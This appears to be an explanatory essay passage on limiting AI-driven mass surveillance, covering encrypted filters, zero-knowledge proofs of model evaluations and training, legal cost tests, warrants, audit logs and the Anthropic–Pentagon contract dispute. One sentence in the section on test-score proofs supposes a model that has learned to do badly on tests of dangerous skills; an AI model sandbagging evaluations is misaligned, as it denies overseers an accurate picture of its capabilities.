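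This limit tends to erode in borderline cases. The American rule on remote access, for example, already requires exporters to find out who will use the chips in a data centre. A register that covers renters as well as owners will soon list individuals unless it exempts small customers. Inspectors could avoid reading customers' conversations with chatbots by re-running only training jobs and checking how the chips are wired together in the machines that serve customers.

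### Answers without the underlying data

A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside. If he has a dog trained to smell explosives, he can open only the bags that make it bark. He then learns nothing about the owners of the bags he leaves closed, except that the dog didn't detect a bomb. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used this example in a 2018 talk about getting more security from surveillance without losing more privacy.

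*Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) proposed a software version of the dog. It relies on *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A neural network checks messages for signs of a crime and produces a prediction, while the messages and the network stay hidden. Trask's prototype used a set of spam messages. Later prototypes have used similar methods to try to pick out pro-ISIS messages and to search several agencies' criminal databases.

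In 2010, while looking for bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near several of the banks to find one that appeared repeatedly. Cryptographers have since designed ways to reveal only the numbers that appear on several lists, so that investigators would never see the rest.

Encrypted computation is much slower than ordinary computation, so it suits a small filter better than a large language model. Encryption also doesn't make the filter more accurate. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of 340 million people, it flags 3.4 million innocent people.

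A more serious problem is that a repressive government may want only a yes-or-no answer. The answers to "Does this person oppose the president?" for 340 million people would fit into 42.5 megabytes. Hiding the network stops criminals from studying it, but also stops the public from finding out what it looks for. A court could examine the network and publish a digital fingerprint of the approved version, which would reveal a later substitution. This works only if the court is independent and somebody checks the fingerprint.

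Yes-or-no answers are much safer when the question is about a data centre. A verdict that a site has kept to its training limit doesn't reveal the company's secrets or anyone's politics.

### How a developer can prove a test result

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one that lets a developer prove how well a secret model does on a test. If a regulator used it, the procedure would go like this:

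1. The regulator decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, its trained parameters. This is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later.
3. Only then does the regulator choose the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them.
4. The developer runs the model and sends the score, with commitments to the results of each layer of the network.
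5. The regulator checks the layers in reverse order, from the score back to the questions. It accepts the result if every check passes and the score is in the agreed range.

The checking is fast because the regulator doesn't repeat the calculation. Most of the work in a neural network is adding up long lists of products. In a method called *sumcheck*, the regulator sends a random number in each round, and the developer answers with a short formula that has to agree with its previous answer. Each round halves what remains to be checked, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that lied about the total would have to guess the random numbers in advance, which is practically impossible.

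For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token test question, producing the proof takes about 131 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. Running the model without a proof takes about 13 trillion operations, or a tenth of a second at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so the proof takes over a thousand times as long. Even so, at $3 per chip-hour, proving the answers to 10,000 such questions would cost only about $1,100. The regulator needs less than half a second to check each proof.

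The developer also has to make the commitment once per model, which takes roughly two minutes per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take 34 to 39 hours on one chip, if the chip had enough memory. These figures are optimistic because Liang and colleagues added up separate timings of the main operations on artificial inputs instead of timing a complete proof.

The proof covers only a test score. It doesn't show how much compute the developer used, or that customers get the same model that the regulator tested. If a model had learned to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, its score would be misleading, but the proof would still be valid.

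### Proofs about training

Proving that a developer trained a model as it declared is far more expensive. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning, a small adjustment to an existing model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving a run that used 8,000 H100s for a year would take 8 million H100s, worth $240 billion, for a year.

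Developers can prove which model produced an answer much faster if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof on the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so a regulator that asked for enough proofs could learn much of the model.

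*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed log for training. At every update, software records a fingerprint of the model and the data, and it replays randomly chosen updates to check that they match. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the log. At that rate, the 8,000-chip run would need about 1,500 extra chips instead of nearly 8 million. The practical version depends on a disguised program that the developer runs but supposedly can't forge or alter. That may be good enough for scientists who want to trust each other's results, the use Liu and Sharma had in mind, but a state with its own codebreakers might well defeat it.

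None of these methods can rule out a second training run on chips the developer never mentioned. To look for those chips, an enforcer would still need the register, the power records and the inspectors.

### The tenfold test

Technical limits last only as long as the law requires them. Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal limit that takes effect automatically as surveillance gets cheaper. Under their rule, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the previous way of getting the same information. The Fourth Amendment would then apply, and the police would normally need a warrant.

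The test fits the Supreme Court's decisions on tracking cars. Following a car with a radio beeper costs about 40% as much as following it with five cars, and the Court allowed this without a warrant. GPS tracking for four weeks costs nearly 300 times less than using a beeper, and the Court treated it as a search. In *Carpenter*, the 2018 case on phone location records, the Court noted how cheaply the police could get them but didn't adopt a cost ratio.

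AI analysis would easily pass the tenfold mark. Paying someone to read one person's messages would cost about $2,190 a year, compared with $2.81 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a 780-fold reduction. But Bankston and Soltani priced only the collection of information and left data mining for later work. A court could apply their test to messages the government already holds only if it accepted that working out something new from old data is itself a search. The case for that is strong, because most people would object at least as much to an official reading their letters as to one storing them unread.

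The result depends on which costs a court counts. In the shop example at the start, replacing the guard with software cut the total cost about 22-fold when the software flagged 1% of the footage, but only 9.6-fold when it flagged 5%. Under a test based on total cost, an agency could avoid the warrant requirement by using software that raised more false alarms, so courts would do better to compare the cost of analysis alone.

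The comparison also needs a sensible starting point. If token prices fall 40% a year, this year's model will never be ten times cheaper than last year's, even though prices fall tenfold in four and a half years. A language model is also more expensive than a keyword search, which costs almost nothing. Bankston and Soltani would compare the model with the last generation of technology that could get the same information, which for understanding ordinary speech was a human reader.

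Critics can also object that price is a poor measure of intrusion. Software that reads handwritten tax returns may be ten times cheaper than a clerk without threatening anyone. Bankston and Soltani admit that drawing the line at a factor of ten is "somewhat arbitrary", and they offer cost as one factor among several. The test is probably most useful for prompting a court or legislature to examine a new technique before it becomes routine.

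### Warrants, purchases and expiry dates

A warrant requirement limits mass surveillance only if each warrant covers a small enough unit, such as one person. Suppose a warrant takes $400 worth of an officer's and a judge's time. Requiring one for each of 340 million people would bring the total to $136 billion, which would restore much of the protection that high costs used to give. If a single warrant could authorize running a query across everyone's messages, the total would be only $400.

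Some searches need to cover many people, as the hunt for the bank robbers did. For these, a judge could approve the exact instructions to the model, the data it may read and the maximum number of people it may identify. If the search exceeded that number, the agency would get no names and would have to go back to court. This safeguard would slow urgent cases, and it would fail if the judge heard only the government's side in secret. A secret American court approved the bulk collection of phone records for years before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later.

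An agency that can't get a warrant may be able to buy the data instead. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but it didn't become law. Such a ban should also cover conclusions drawn from the records, because a contractor could otherwise buy the data, analyze them with an AI model and sell the agency a list of names. Investigators would lose some cheap leads, and the ban would be hard to enforce against foreign sellers.

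Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider surveillance powers. One part of the Patriot Act lapsed in 2020 because Congress didn't renew it. But Congress renewed another surveillance power, Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. Data need their own deletion dates, because better models will let governments find things in old records that nobody could have found when the records were collected. Deleting records early will sometimes destroy evidence of a crime that is discovered later.

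Penalties for using the data for other purposes are hard to enforce against a government, because it employs the prosecutors. A law can partly solve this by letting the people affected sue, though they can do so only if they learn of the misuse. Damages of $1,000 a person for secretly searching 340 million people's messages for critics would total $340 billion, while the search itself would cost only 18 cents a person.

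### Dividing control

One way to prevent a secret search is to require several organisations to approve it, perhaps by giving each one part of a decryption key. Suppose three organisations decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request and a 10% chance of blocking a proper one.

| Approvals needed | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
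| Any one of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring approval from two of the three bodies seems a reasonable compromise, but only if the bodies are independent. If a president can dismiss the heads of all three, they may all approve the same improper request, and requiring a second approval adds little protection. Rival states are more independent of each other, which makes them better guardians of a shared system for inspecting data centres, but they are also more likely to block an inspection for reasons unrelated to its merits. An agreement could let a routine inspection go ahead unless two parties object, and require more approvals for anything that reveals code or names.

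### Watching the watchers

AI makes it cheap to check what officials do with a surveillance system. Suppose 10,000 analysts each make 50 searches a day, or 125 million a year. If each log entry is 500 tokens, Luna could read the year's log for about $62,500. People could also check a random sample. If one search in 1,000 is improper, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample would cost $19,000 at ten minutes per search and $38 an hour.

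Any tampering with the log has to be detectable. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, as in Liu and Sharma's training logs, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. If the agency publishes the latest fingerprint every day, it can't rewrite the whole log unnoticed. Garfinkel was hopeful that automating surveillance could make accountability easier, and logs are a good reason to agree with him, because a program can record every file it opens, while an officer can look at a file without leaving a trace.

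A log can still omit the real reason for a search. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, describes a hypothetical American tax service whose staff have been replaced by AI agents. Its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent sees only an order to audit one taxpayer and can't tell that the choice was political. A reviewer with the whole log might notice that donors to the opposition make up 1% of taxpayers but 20% of audits. That reviewer must be able to publish the finding without permission from the people who ordered the audits.

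The post also points out that human officials go home and read the news, so they may understand what they are being asked to do. A law could preserve this by requiring a named person to approve each home search, arrest or account closure, and by protecting anyone who refuses. Requiring approval would give up some of the savings from automation, and the safeguard fails when the person has no time to think. For example, 500 investigators deciding on 3.4 million alarms in a year would have about 18 minutes for each, and many would probably just accept the software's recommendation.

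### When the supplier refuses

Companies that supply AI can also refuse certain uses of it. Anthropic allowed the US military to use its Claude models, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new language, and the company refused two days later. In March he declared its products a supply chain risk, and the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

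The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of AI, while Anthropic wanted a stricter contract. The disagreement mattered because the law allows a lot of surveillance. A government that buys location records and has AI analyse them may be acting lawfully, and a contract for "any lawful use" would then permit it.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at around the same time. According to its employee's post, both sides understood that the department wouldn't use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing data it had bought about Americans. OpenAI also wouldn't work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for the time being, and OpenAI's leaders promised to announce any change. The agreement didn't rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, and it didn't cover domestic agencies such as the FBI.

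OpenAI kept the right to run its own safeguards and to station engineers with the customer. The post argues that these measures don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests. If a safeguard caught only one improper request in 10,000, a million improper requests would still raise about 100 alarms. But that safeguard would probably miss a search for a single journalist, and in classified work the public might never hear about the alarms.

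Anthropic sued over two separate designations, with opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the government didn't need to show bad motives, that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that this wasn't punishment for its views.

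On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), judged a rehearing likely. The designation remains in force for now.

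Many people who dislike mass surveillance would still object to a company setting the rules. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and another company could use the same freedom to obstruct a policy that voters want. The majority also worried that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. These are good reasons for Congress to set the limits on surveillance, but weaker reasons to punish a supplier that states its terms openly, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

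Supplier limits are fragile. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which will make other companies hesitate to set similar limits. A government can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, with no supplier to object. A refusal can delay a surveillance programme and bring it to public attention, but only a law that binds the government can cover every model it might use.

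### A checklist for judging a proposal

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What does the system watch now, and what will it watch in five years? | A falling threshold that reaches home computers |
| What does it record about individuals? | Officials can add new fields without a new law |
| What would a second use cost, and who would notice? | Somebody only has to change the model's instructions |
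| How many innocent people will it flag, and who pays for the mistakes? | A single accuracy figure and no budget for follow-up |
| Does a warrant cover one person or one question? | One approval opens everybody's records, or bought data need none |
| When do the powers end, and when does the agency delete the data? | The powers expire but the archive stays |
| Who has to approve a search? | All of them answer to the same person |
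| Who reads the logs? | The auditors need the agency's permission to publish |
| Who can refuse to carry out an order? | Nobody, or only people who would lose their jobs |
| How would the enforcer find activity that nobody declared? | The plan relies entirely on proofs from the parties it checks |
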